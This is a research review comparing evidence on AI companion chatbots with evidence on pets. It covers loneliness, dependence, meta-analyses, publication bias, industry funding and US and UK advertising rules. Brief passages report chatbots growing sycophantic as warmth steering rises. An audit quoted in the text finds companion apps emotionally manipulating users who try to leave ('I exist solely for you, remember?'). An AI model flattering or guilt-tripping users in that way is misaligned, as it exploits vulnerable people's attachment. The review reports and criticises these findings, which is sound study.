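Kirk and colleagues classified participants by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell over the month. Liking fell and sadness rose for 23% of participants, which the paper describes as signals of dependency forming. That label is too strong, because it would apply to someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point, even if their use was easy to control and did no harm. If the two measures had risen or fallen at random, 25% of people would have been in this group.

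The comparison between chatbots is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people given a warm chatbot than among those given a cold one (one extra person in every 23). The difference was about 9 points between people who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot and people who debated policy with a cold one. Warmth therefore seems to make the pattern more common, though the pattern may be harmless. Dog owners can show the same pattern, since a puppy is most exciting in its first month but its owner would be much sadder to lose it ten years later.

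Kirk and colleagues anticipate this objection. They point out that people in a deepening human relationship feel better understood as the novelty fades, whereas their participants felt less understood by the chatbot each week (a fall of 1.7 points, and more with warmer versions). This is a fair reason to think the bond was shallow, but it doesn't show that people could not give it up.

The health result is usefully precise. People who used a warm chatbot for four weeks ended up with emotional health within about a twentieth of a standard deviation of those who used a cold one. But everyone in the main experiment used AI, so both kinds of chatbot could have improved health, or damaged it, by the same amount. The abstract's claim that relationship-seeking AI fails "to confer the nourishment" that human relationships offer therefore goes further than this comparison supports.

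The single-session study comes closer to a comparison with no AI, because its participants had no further conversations with the study's chatbot for a month. Compared with them, people who discussed policy every day had slightly better emotional health (0.09 SD), while people who discussed personal matters were about the same (0.01 SD). The interval printed for the first figure, 0.08 to 0.25, must contain an error, because the estimate should lie near the middle. More importantly, the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of them. People who sign up for daily sessions may differ from those who sign up for one, and participants who were doing badly had more time to drop out of the month-long study.

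In the randomised experiment, personal conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than policy debates did (−0.06 SD), a difference too small for most people to notice. The trial by Fang and colleagues also found a small disadvantage for personal topics.

As the researchers turned up the steering vector, the model became more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% in tests over a slightly wider range of steering strengths than the experiment used. Some of the attachment could therefore be a response to the model's agreement rather than its friendliness.

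Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, and the warmest chatbot put some people off. When the researchers scored 100 commercial models, the typical one released in 2025 matched a setting of about 0.28, and newer models tended to be warmer. Ordinary assistants were approaching the level at which attachment was strongest, so people may encounter that level without using a companion app.

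### Two weeks without ChatGPT

If people depend on AI, stopping should be hard for them, and if AI displaces time with other people, stopping should bring some of that time back. Zhao and colleagues tested this in a deactivation experiment in the summer of 2026, with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

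Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is one point. People in the two-week group also met others in person more often (0.18 SD) and felt more supported (0.10 SD). Their emotional state, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly.

Chatbots could displace human contact in two ways. An hour with a chatbot might replace an hour with a friend, or the chatbot might meet a need that would otherwise have sent someone to another person. The second can happen even in a short exchange. A man who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning his mother also misses whatever else they would have talked about. In their written comments, 8% of the two-week group said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 19% described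 seeking more interaction in general. About 42% noticed little or no change.

The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fall in loneliness came through these social changes. In separate models, more time socialising accounted for 0.025 SD of the fall and greater satisfaction with socialising for 0.054 SD. They call this analysis exploratory, and it assumes that nothing else affected both people's social lives and their loneliness. People who had used AI for more minutes a day should have regained more time, but their loneliness fell no further than that of lighter users, which fits displacement less well. Loneliness did fall further among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer.

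The main finding is plausible but fragile. More people left the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), probably because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying and the one-day group less than $6. In a simple comparison at the end, the result would disappear if those who left the one-day group had improved by about 0.4 SD more than those who stayed (0.26 × 0.4 ≈ 0.10). The researchers also changed their pre-registered main analysis, though they report that an analysis closer to the original plan, adjusted for dropouts, gave estimates of similar size and direction.

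Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given up something for two weeks may like to think it did them good. The follow-up gives some reason to worry that this biased their answers. Two weeks after the experiment, 442 people answered another survey, in which the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.16 SD) and reported spending much less time on AI. But among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in time or messages. The records cover only one service and fewer people, so the self-reports could still be right. The lack of change in reported mood also supports the loneliness result, because a general wish to give pleasing answers should have improved reported mood too.

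The experiment provides little evidence about companions, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. It tests whether assistants displace human contact as a side effect of being useful. Someone who gave up a companion would also lose a source of comfort, and might become lonelier, at least for a while. In the French trial described by Osmonbekov, which is closer to companionship, people assigned to have personal conversations with a chatbot spent less time with friends and family.

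The experiment also does not show that dependence is rare. In the two-week group, 81% of those who finished complied fully, and their average mood did not suffer, so most of them could evidently do without AI for two weeks. But Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to stop for $40 a week. The people who matter most to a study of dependence, those who could not face two weeks without ChatGPT, would have declined.

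### When the company changes or withdraws the companion

Companies sometimes remove a companion or one of its features from everybody at once, including users who would never have volunteered to give it up. In February 2023 Replika took away erotic role-play without warning. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, a model that some users regarded as a friend. Many users protested.

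De Freitas summarises a study of Reddit posts before and after both changes. Posts became sadder and contained more language suggesting poor mental health, and the reaction was stronger among Replika users. People who had described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to write this way and to long for the earlier version. In an earlier study by Jaime Banks, 58 users of the companion app Soulmate gave written accounts around the time it shut down. Many compared the loss to a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

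Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for a general pattern. They collected 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company had changed, restricted or closed a companion. Eleven were withdrawals of a service, character or model. For the 19 cases with a clear date and enough discussion, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. Their method, an interrupted time series, separates a sudden jump from changes that were already under way:

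distress in posts = usual level + earlier trend + changes elsewhere on Reddit + jump on the day + new trend afterwards

To estimate changes elsewhere, the researchers used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. After a typical disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. These are relative increases, so if 10 posts in 1,000 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 11 would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 1% to a rise of 25%. Loneliness and depression showed no clear average increase.

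Stress then declined by about 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend, fast enough to cancel the initial jump in roughly two weeks. This looks more like a short period of upset than lasting harm, though the researchers did not follow the forums for longer than that.

The effects were larger when a change removed something users relied on to maintain the relationship, such as a particular model or the ability to talk romantically. The jump in suicidal language was then 46% larger in terms of odds, and the jump in loneliness 35% larger. Do and colleagues classed all five cases in which a company narrowed what users could discuss as breaks in the relationship, even though the chatbot was still available.

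These figures may overstate the usual reaction. The researchers left out changes that drew no visible objection from users, unless those changes cut off access altogether. They also measured posts rather than people. If a controversial update brings angry users back to a forum while contented ones stay silent, the average distress expressed in posts will rise even if nobody's feelings have changed.

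The software that classified the posts may have misread some of them, as in the Reddit study by Yuan and colleagues. Where the relationship was broken, grief-related language became more emotionally positive on average, an odd result that suggests grief is hard to measure this way. Perhaps people who had lost a companion wrote about it fondly, as mourners often do.

Even if we could measure distress perfectly, we could not tell from it whether users had been dependent. Vasiliu compares users' grief and anger over Replika's change to withdrawal, but people may feel both when a dog dies. Suppose 80% of people with a healthy attachment to a companion would be distressed by losing it, and so would 80% of dependent people. A user's distress would then be no evidence of which group she belonged to. We would need to know whether she had tried to cut down before the change, and whether her use had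 harmed her sleep, work or friendships.

Users' distress at losing a companion is equally hard to interpret as evidence that it benefited them. Users who say they cannot cope without a companion may have lost a real source of support, or they may have let other sources of support lapse while they had it. Their distress is strong evidence only that the attachment was real and that a company can hurt people by ending access.

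Companies can also exploit attachment without withdrawing anything. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave a conversation. One chatbot wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment with ordinary adults, such messages made people stay longer. Long sessions may therefore partly reflect this pressure, so usage logs alone are a poor measure of craving.

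Some of the pain of losing access seems avoidable, whether or not the attachment was healthy. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an interaction with an AI reduced their sense of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. In the Reddit data, loneliness rose more when a company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old model for a time. Companies offered such help in only 8 of the 30 disruptions.

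## Pooled results, unpublished studies and industry funding

When studies disagree, as they do on both pets and chatbots, researchers can combine their results. The simplest way is to count how many studies found each result. Rodriguez and colleagues did this for pets and loneliness, using 13 studies from 1986 to 2014 and eight later ones. Six found that owners were less lonely, twelve found no association, and three had mixed results.

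Small studies often miss real effects, so a count of twelve studies that found no association and six that found owners less lonely doesn't rule out a benefit from pets. With 50 people per group, a true effect of 0.2 SD would be statistically significant only about 17% of the time, so most studies would count as finding no association. If owners and non-owners were equally lonely, only about one study in 40 would find owners significantly less lonely, far fewer than the six out of 21 that did. Pets may help, owners may differ from other people in ways that protect them from loneliness, or some studies that found no association may be missing from the count.

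### An average of 0.068

A meta-analysis averages the effects found in several studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Martins, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Pet’s influence on humans’ daily physical activity and mental health*, combined 135 results on mental health from 32 studies. Pet owners had better mental health than people without pets by 0.068 standard deviations (p = 0.02). This means the average owner has better mental health than about 53% of non-owners, and a single study would need about 3,500 people per group to detect the difference. The analysis included no randomised trials, so confounding could easily account for an effect this small.

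The studies also disagreed a great deal. In Canada, Cloutier and Peetz found that people with pets rated their relationships with their partners about 0.5 SD higher. Phillipou and colleagues found that Australian owners had a quality of life about 0.2 SD lower during a COVID-19 lockdown. Researchers measure such disagreement with a statistic called I². They first calculate *Q*, which adds up the squared distance of each result from the average, counted in standard errors. If all *k* results reflected the same true effect, *Q* would be about *k* − 1. I² is the share of *Q* above that level:

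I² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *Q*

For mental health, I² was 96%, so *Q* was about 25 times as large as expected from chance alone. The differences between studies may still be modest, because large studies have tiny standard errors and even modest differences between them can produce a high I². One Korean study in this analysis had more than 42,000 participants. Still, the average of 0.068 describes few of the individual studies well.

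The paper's results for loneliness contradict each other. It reports an effect of −0.036 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.088 to 0.017. That interval includes zero, so the reported p-value of 0.005 is impossible. The discussion section states that owners are more likely to be lonely, but the conclusion suggests that they are less lonely.

### How missing studies create an effect

Publication bias is the tendency of positive results to be published and null results not to be. Suppose that pets have no effect, that 1,000 teams each compare 50 owners with 50 other people, and that journals publish only significant results in favour of pets. With groups of that size, the standard error is 0.2 SD and a result has to exceed 0.39 SD to be significant. About 25 of the 1,000 teams will get such a result by luck. The average of those 25 results is the standard error times the height of the bell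 curve at the cut-off (0.058), divided by the share of studies beyond it (0.025):

published average = 0.2 × 0.058 / 0.025 ≈ 0.47 SD

Pooling the 25 papers would show a medium-sized benefit from something that has no effect. Their results would also be unusually consistent (I² = 0%), because they would all lie just above the same cut-off. Close agreement between published studies therefore doesn't guarantee that their results are right.

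Real journals are less strict than this. If they also published a tenth of the other 975 studies, the average would fall to about 0.09 SD, which is still more than the 0.068 that Martins and colleagues found for pets. But many of the studies they pooled had far more than 50 people per group, and selective publication exaggerates the average less when studies are larger. If journals published only significant positive results, the published average would be 0.23 SD for studies with 200 people per group and 0.12 SD for studies with 800.

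Because small studies exaggerate more, missing studies can leave a visible pattern. A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large studies cluster near the top, and small ones spread out evenly below them if nothing is missing. If small null studies are missing, one of the lower corners is empty. Egger's test checks for this by fitting a line through the studies:

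effect = *a* + *b* × standard error

If *b* is clearly different from zero, small and large studies give systematically different results. In the mental health analysis by Martins and colleagues, the plot looked symmetrical and the test was not significant (p = 0.34).

A result like that does not rule out publication bias. The test relies on differences in precision between studies, so it can't detect that the whole effect is spurious in the invented example, where every study has the same standard error. It also often misses bias when there are few studies, or when they disagree for other reasons, as the pet studies do. And it can't detect confounding that affects large and small studies alike. A significant result doesn't prove publication bias either, because small trials sometimes get better results by giving each participant more attention.

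A more direct check is to find the unpublished studies. *The effects of assistance dogs on psychosocial health and wellbeing*, a systematic review of guide dogs, hearing dogs and service dogs, included unpublished theses as well as journal papers. Its 27 studies made 147 comparisons. People without a dog did better in three, and the table shows the rest.

| | Better with a dog | No difference | Share better |
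|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 36 | 43 | 46% |
| Unpublished theses | 8 | 57 | 12% |

The theses and papers had similar average sample sizes, so the theses were not simply worse at detecting benefits. Someone who read only the journals would think that assistance dogs improve nearly half of the outcomes measured, but the figure for all 147 comparisons is 30%. That is still more than chance alone would produce. However, only one of the 27 studies assigned dogs at random, and the review notes that other researchers have criticised that study for its implausibly large effects and high retention.

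Rodriguez and colleagues cite John Ioannidis's 2005 argument that false findings are especially common in fields with small studies, small effects, flexible methods and sudden popularity. They counted 60 papers mentioning therapy dogs in 2010 and 237 in 2019. Research on AI companions has developed under much the same conditions.

### Who pays for research on pets

James Serpell's earliest work on pets had funding from what is now the Waltham Petcare Science Institute, a division of Mars, which sells pet food and veterinary care. "There was no other source of funding, really," he told Undark. In 2008 Mars formed a partnership with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Mars contributed $250,000 in the first year and the government $1.75 million.

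Waltham gave up the right to choose who received the grants. NICHD's *Processes in Social & Affective Development*, a web page by the NIH institute that ran the partnership, lists the questions the partnership set out to study, including how pets affect children's allergies and asthma, and whether therapy with animals is safe and effective. These are fair questions, and the answers could have been unwelcome. The partnership ended in 2022, though Mars still funds its own research.

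The Human Animal Bond Research Institute (HABRI) has a more openly promotional purpose. Pet companies launched it in 2010, and its key funders have included Petco, Purina and the veterinary drug company Zoetis. In 2014 Steven Feldman, now its president, told a conference of pet bloggers that animals improve people's lives and that "we're going to use science to prove it". According to HABRI's *Impact Report 2025* (2025), it funds research "to document the health benefits of companion animals" and serves as "the positive voice for pet ownership". It has spent more than $4 million on 63 academic projects, which have produced over 40 journal papers. Its board includes executives from Mars Petcare, Nestlé Purina and Zoetis.

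The report lists six results from this research, all favourable, including that fostering a shelter cat "can alleviate loneliness" in older adults. Two pages later, HABRI describes the same work as a pilot study and announces a larger project that will add a control group. HABRI is advertising a benefit that it has yet to test with a control group, though paying for that test is a good use of the money.

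Hal Herzog, the field's best-known sceptic, told Undark that he had seen little evidence of industry money changing the science, and that companies had mostly "funded pretty good studies". Megan Mueller and Kerri Rodriguez, who have both received industry funding, said they had never felt pressure to produce a particular result. Industry-funded researchers have also published studies that found little benefit from pets.

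Serpell was more ambivalent. He said a company will probably not fund a researcher again if the results disappoint it, and that pet companies prefer not to draw attention to subjects such as dog bites. Marion Nestle, who studies corporate influence on science at New York University, said that sponsors choose studies they expect to turn out well, and that funding can unconsciously affect how researchers interpret their results. Feldman said funders can tell HABRI what they hope to see but have no influence once a project begins. He acknowledged that HABRI may emphasise positive results.

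These accounts are compatible, because a company can pay for an honest, well-designed study and still influence the field through its choice of which studies to fund and which results to publicise. Funnel plots cannot reveal studies that were never funded. In Raconteur's *Paws and effect*, an interview about a large new study of pets and wellbeing, Mars says it is committed to advocating for pets and needs evidence "of the contribution pets make". A study designed to meet that need may be rigorous, but it is unlikely to examine who would be better off without a dog.

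### Pooled results for chatbots and robots

The pooled results for AI look much better than those for pets. *Efficacy of relational agents for loneliness across age groups* (Sha, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of robots and software designed to build a relationship with the user. Loneliness fell by 0.55 standard deviations on average. But the studies had only 286 participants in total, and the smallest had four. Nine studies had no control group, and the reviewers rated 13 of the 14 at high risk of bias.

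Most of the studies were not about chatbots either. Nine used robots, such as the seal PARO and Sony's robot puppy, and the average participant was about 75 years old. Of the five that used software, three tested programs that taught social skills or helped people find company. The other two tested Amazon's Alexa and Laura, an animated character developed at MIT. The search ended in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT was released.

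Egger's test was significant this time (p = 0.004). The researchers also used trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies to make the funnel plot symmetrical and then recalculates the average. This reduced the benefit to 0.20 SD, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Sha and colleagues think this overcorrects, because it assumes that researchers hid studies in which the machines made people lonelier, whereas failed treatments usually have no effect. But even if a treatment has no effect, about half of all tiny studies will find people slightly lonelier afterwards by chance, and researchers could have left those results unpublished.

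Four other meta-analyses address similar questions. *Wired for companionship* pooled studies of social robots for older people. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* covered talking software and robots for older people without cognitive impairment. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* included only randomised trials. *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness* (Meier, 2026) also included only randomised trials, but accepted any technology, including video calls, and people of any age.

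| Meta-analysis | Evidence on loneliness | Change in loneliness (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | 14 studies, five with a control group | −0.55 | −0.88 to −0.23 |
| *Wired for companionship* | 19 studies, eight with a control group | −0.59 | −0.92 to −0.26 |
| *Autonomous conversational agents* | Changes before and after use, without comparison groups | −0.35 | Not available |
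| *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents* | 3 randomised trials, 190 people | −0.67 | −2.57 to 1.23 |
| Meier | 7 randomised trials, 580 people | −0.21 | −0.59 to 0.17 |

The two analyses limited to randomised trials did not find a significant benefit. When Sha and colleagues looked only at their five randomised trials, the benefit was 0.44 SD, but it was no longer significant after they adjusted for the small number of studies. Missing control groups may not fully explain the difference, because in *Wired for companionship* the controlled studies found a larger average effect than the full set did, though the estimate was very uncertain.

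Meier also calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would lie in a similar trial in a new setting. It ranged from a fall in loneliness of 1.14 SD to a rise of 0.63 SD, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular product would do. Egger's test was significant, which suggested that studies were missing, but trim-and-fill found none to add. In the analysis of autonomous agents, Egger's test found no sign of bias (p = 0.295), but this doesn't make the estimate reliable, because it is based on changes that might have happened without the agents.

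Research on mental health chatbots is more extensive. He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, searched for randomised trials up to May 2022. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, summarise what is almost certainly the same analysis. Across 32 trials, chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant long-term effect. Most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so the long-term result is only weak evidence that the benefit disappears. Quan and colleagues also cite a separate meta-analysis in which symptoms improved but overall psychological wellbeing did not.

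Other approaches do seem able to have lasting effects on loneliness. *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?*, a review of 280 studies of all kinds of programmes, found that effects one to six months after a programme were similar to those at its end, but its authors rated their confidence in the estimates as low or very low.

None of these analyses estimates the effect of companion chatbots as people now use them. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on both therapy and companion chatbots, reports that randomised trials are more common for therapy chatbots, while evidence on companions is more often qualitative or observational. Even if a chatbot that teaches someone to question anxious thoughts works well, we can't infer from this whether an evening's conversation with Replika does any good. Much of the technology studied is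 also out of date. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, note that most previous reviews covered chatbots that follow rules or choose from stored replies.

Pooling the newer trials would not solve the problem yet. Four of them each compared a chatbot with a different alternative, either a waitlist, ordinary life, journaling or word games. If researchers weighted these trials by size, the French trial would get more than 90% of the weight, so the average would be close to its result alone. Weighting them more equally would produce an average that didn't measure a chatbot's effect relative to any one alternative.

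### Company money and company data

AI companies are closely involved in this research too. Two of the researchers who tested the Flourish app work for its maker, and Intuition Robotics mostly ran the study of its own product, ElliQ. According to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app maker's website, OpenAI funded the month-long ChatGPT trial and employed four of its researchers. As with pets, company involvement has not always led to flattering results. The ChatGPT paper highlighted the link between heavy use and both loneliness and emotional dependence.

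Moen also describes a related study by OpenAI staff, who analysed more than 3 million conversations and 4,076 survey responses. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and the heaviest users showed signs of emotional dependence. Outside researchers could not have done this study without the company's help.

Companies have more control over data on AI companions than over data on pets. Mars cannot stop anyone from surveying dog owners, but a chatbot's maker holds the records of who used it, for how long, and what they did after an update. Outside researchers usually have to ask users to share their own records. In the Character.AI survey, 237 of 1,131 people shared theirs. If one user in 100 had a serious problem, a group of 237 would include only two or three of them, perhaps fewer, because people may be least willing to share the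 conversations that worry them most.

This also makes publication bias harder to detect. Reviewers of assistance dog research could find null results in university theses, but if a company tests a warmer companion on half of its users, finds that those users become lonelier, and keeps the result to itself, nobody outside the company will know the study exists.

### What reaches the news

Undark reports that the pet industry has promoted feel-good findings in press releases, and that these findings have then dominated news coverage. Null results sometimes get attention too. Nautilus' *Does Having a Pet Really Improve Our Health?* (2026) covered the Swiss survey by Marti and colleagues on the day it was published, but called it a "review study", which makes one survey sound like a summary of the field.

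Both cheerful and alarming findings about AI companions make good headlines. In November 2026, ResponseSource distributed a press release about research at Durham University with 1,447 participants, under a headline stating that companions reduce loneliness. The text reports that a sense of belonging and self-esteem were "associated with" lower loneliness, but does not indicate that the researchers randomised who used a companion. It also warns that some users may come to prefer AI to people, which the headline leaves out.

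Alarming coverage can go beyond the evidence in the same way, as Stanford's account of the Character.AI survey did. The most widely reported finding of the ChatGPT trial was only a correlation. Journalists have less to write about when a trial finds that Replika and word games had much the same effect on loneliness.

Unlike ordinary publication bias, selecting significant results in both directions can leave the average correct while exaggerating how much the effects vary. Suppose that, of the 1,000 studies of something that does nothing, only those with significant results in either direction are published and reported. About 25 will show a benefit averaging 0.47 SD, and about 25 will show a harm of the same size. Their average will correctly be zero, but I² will be about 82%, and readers will see no studies with small effects. They could reasonably conclude that companions help some users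 a great deal and badly harm others, when in fact companions affect nobody.

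## What regulators require before a health claim is advertised

In the United States, a company may not advertise a correlation as a benefit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, requires companies to have evidence for a health claim before they publish it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which health software counts as a medical device. In the UK, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets out the evidence that the health service should expect from digital products. None of them wrote these rules specifically for AI companions.

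### The FTC's evidence standard

The FTC asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning research that experts in the relevant field have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The research must also support the claim when considered with all the other relevant evidence, so a company can't cite one favourable trial and ignore better ones that contradict it. *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, published by the agency's staff in December 2022, explains this standard. It covers health apps as well as pills and foods, and it treats press releases, interviews and social media posts as advertising.

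In general, the staff expect randomised, controlled trials in people. Researchers should name their outcomes in advance, include dropouts in the analysis, and correct for testing several outcomes. They should follow participants long enough to support any suggestion that the benefit lasts, and the benefit must be large enough to matter. Ideally, neither participants nor researchers know who is in which group, but the staff accept that this is sometimes impossible, as it is when people know they are talking to a chatbot.

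Improvement in the treated group is not enough to support a health claim. In one of the staff's invented examples, people with osteoarthritis feel better after drinking a protein shake for 90 days, but people given a placebo improve about as much. The company therefore can't claim that the shake treats osteoarthritis.

The guidance allows observational studies to replace trials only if experts in the field accept them as a substitute and trials are not feasible. Unlike a chatbot company, a pet company could at least argue that trials are not feasible.

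The guidance is not law, and industry lawyers dispute its emphasis on trials. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* argues that FTC staff abandoned an earlier, more flexible standard. Keller and Heckman, another law firm, cites a case in which a court sided with Bayer after the FTC's expert insisted on a randomised, placebo-controlled, double-blind study of the full product. The FTC itself has said that not every health claim needs a randomised trial, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC 'clarifies' claims substantiation of Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023). A company might therefore defend a modest claim with weaker evidence, but it would still need to show that experts consider that evidence adequate.

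FTC staff write that surveys of consumer experiences are "never sufficient" to show what a health product does, because people may be describing a placebo effect. Their example is a supplement whose maker accurately reports that more than 75% of customers noticed better memory. The 95% figure for the ElliQ robot is the same kind of evidence.

An advertiser who prints a testimonial must be able to prove what it implies. If an app's website quotes customers whose insomnia disappeared within a week, the company needs scientific evidence that the app treats insomnia, even if every customer is telling the truth. If customers can't generally expect such results, the company must clearly state what a typical user can expect, and adding "results not typical" is not enough. By the same reasoning, Replika's maker would need good evidence that the app prevents suicide before it could advertise with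 the story of a student who credited the app with saving their life.

### Where wellness ends and medicine begins

The FDA's rules depend on what a company intends its product to do. US law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease or condition. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains how the agency applies this exclusion. A product qualifies if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk.

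The guidance lists the uses that count as wellness when a company mentions no disease: managing weight, fitness, stress or sleep, and improving mental sharpness, self-esteem or sexual function. An app that plays music to "soothe and relax" qualifies, but not if it claims to help treat an anxiety disorder.

The FDA's wellness policy does not list loneliness. A company could reasonably argue that easing loneliness belongs with managing stress or improving self-esteem, since loneliness is not a psychiatric diagnosis. On a strict reading, though, the policy does not cover claims about loneliness. That would not automatically make the chatbot a medical device, because the FDA would still have to decide that its maker intended it for a disease or condition.

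A company can mention a disease and still have the FDA treat its product as a wellness product if it words the claim carefully. The FDA accepts that software for tracking sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle. The FTC's staff, however, consider words such as "may" and "helps" too vague to warn consumers that the evidence is limited, so a phrase that keeps an app out of FDA review could still be deceptive advertising. The FDA also states that classing a product as wellness does not mean anyone has shown that it is safe or effective.

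The test for low risk is mostly about physical danger. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology, such as lasers or radiation, that could endanger people without specific controls. Emotional dependence could arguably count as a danger of this last kind, but none of the guidance's examples resemble it.

### What the FDA's advisers said about AI therapy

In November 2025, two months before the FDA issued that guidance, its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss medical devices that use generative AI for mental health, not general-purpose chatbots. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

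The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Members thought it could reach people who lacked care, but they worried that it might miss signs of self-harm, give unsafe advice or encourage dependence. They wanted trials to measure both symptoms and how well people functioned in daily life.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that committee members felt waitlist controls, the usual comparison group, "may not be ideal". For a version of the chatbot sold without a prescription, they wanted long, high-quality trials run by independent investigators. They recommended label warnings about overuse and listed unhealthy one-sided relationships with the chatbot among the risks.

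Speakers at the meeting disagreed about the existing evidence. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth described a randomised trial in which a purpose-built chatbot, Therabot, improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Brooke Trainum said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. Jacobson said well-designed systems should direct a patient's bond with the chatbot towards treatment instead of companionship, so even a successful trial of Therabot would be poor evidence for a companion app.

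The committee only advises the FDA. The revised wellness guidance does not mention chatbots or dependence. The revision mainly added criteria for wearable sensors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.

### The UK's tiers

NICE's Evidence Standards Framework helps the National Health Service and other buyers judge digital products. The 2022 version sorts these products into three tiers by purpose:

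- Tier A products save money or staff time without directly affecting anyone's health.
- Tier B products help people look after their own health or communicate about it, for example through diaries or advice on healthy habits.
- Tier C products diagnose or treat a condition, or guide decisions about care.

NICE expects the strongest evidence for tier C. The 2019 edition of its framework, which numbered the tiers differently, set the minimum evidence for a treatment as a high-quality study comparing groups, with or without random assignment. Best practice was a randomised trial in a setting relevant to UK care.

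In the UK, the Advertising Standards Authority deals with misleading advertisements. NICE's tiers are not advertising rules, and a company that sells directly to the public can ignore them.

### Three sentences under the rules

The same chatbot would have to meet very different requirements depending on how its maker described it. The table applies each set of rules to three possible advertisements. The entries for the first two advertisements are interpretations, because none of the three bodies' documents described here gives loneliness as an example.

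| Advertisement | FTC | FDA | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Feel less alone tonight" | Evidence of short-term relief, probably from a randomised experiment | Probably no review | Probably tier B |
| "Reduces loneliness" | Randomised trials long enough to show a lasting benefit | Probably no review, unless the company also mentions a disease | Probably tier B |
| "Treats depression" | Randomised trials in people with depression | Review as a medical device before sale | Tier C |

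The claim "Feel less alone tonight" is the easiest to support, because De Freitas and colleagues found this kind of relief in randomised experiments. But they tested their own chatbot, Jessie, on people who do paid tasks online. The FTC expects evidence to match both the advertised product and its intended customers, so a company selling a different app to isolated widowers could not rely on that result alone.

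The FTC judges the overall impression an advertisement gives. Suppose the words appear between a picture of a woman crying alone and one of her laughing at a party months later. Consumers would probably take the advertisement to mean that the app changes people's lives, and the company would need evidence of that.

A company could also argue that "feel less alone" describes a passing mood, not a health benefit. The FTC might not accept this. Its staff ask for stronger evidence when a placebo effect could explain a benefit or when the problem varies naturally, and both are true of loneliness.

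The claim that an AI companion "reduces loneliness" would be hard to defend in an advertisement today. It has no time limit, so many readers would expect a lasting change. The most favourable evidence, from the trial of the Flourish app, is weak, and other trials found no benefit or even harm. Flourish's maker could argue that its app is different because it encourages students to see other people. The FTC accepts that differences between products can explain conflicting results, but the company would have to show that this difference explained them.

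A claim that a chatbot "treats depression" falls under all three sets of rules. The FTC staff describe a similar case, in which a company tests a brain stimulation device on people with depression and finds a benefit on one of eight measures. They say the company can't advertise any benefit for depression on that basis. The FDA would also have to assess the chatbot's safety and effectiveness before its maker could sell it as a treatment.

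### The complaint about Replika

In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company that makes Replika, which they accused of using deceptive marketing to target vulnerable people (Chow, 2025, *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*). Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) summarises the case. The groups alleged that Luka promised therapeutic benefits that no clinical research had confirmed, misstated scientific studies and published testimonials from users who did not exist. They also alleged that Replika's humanlike design leads users into emotional dependence.

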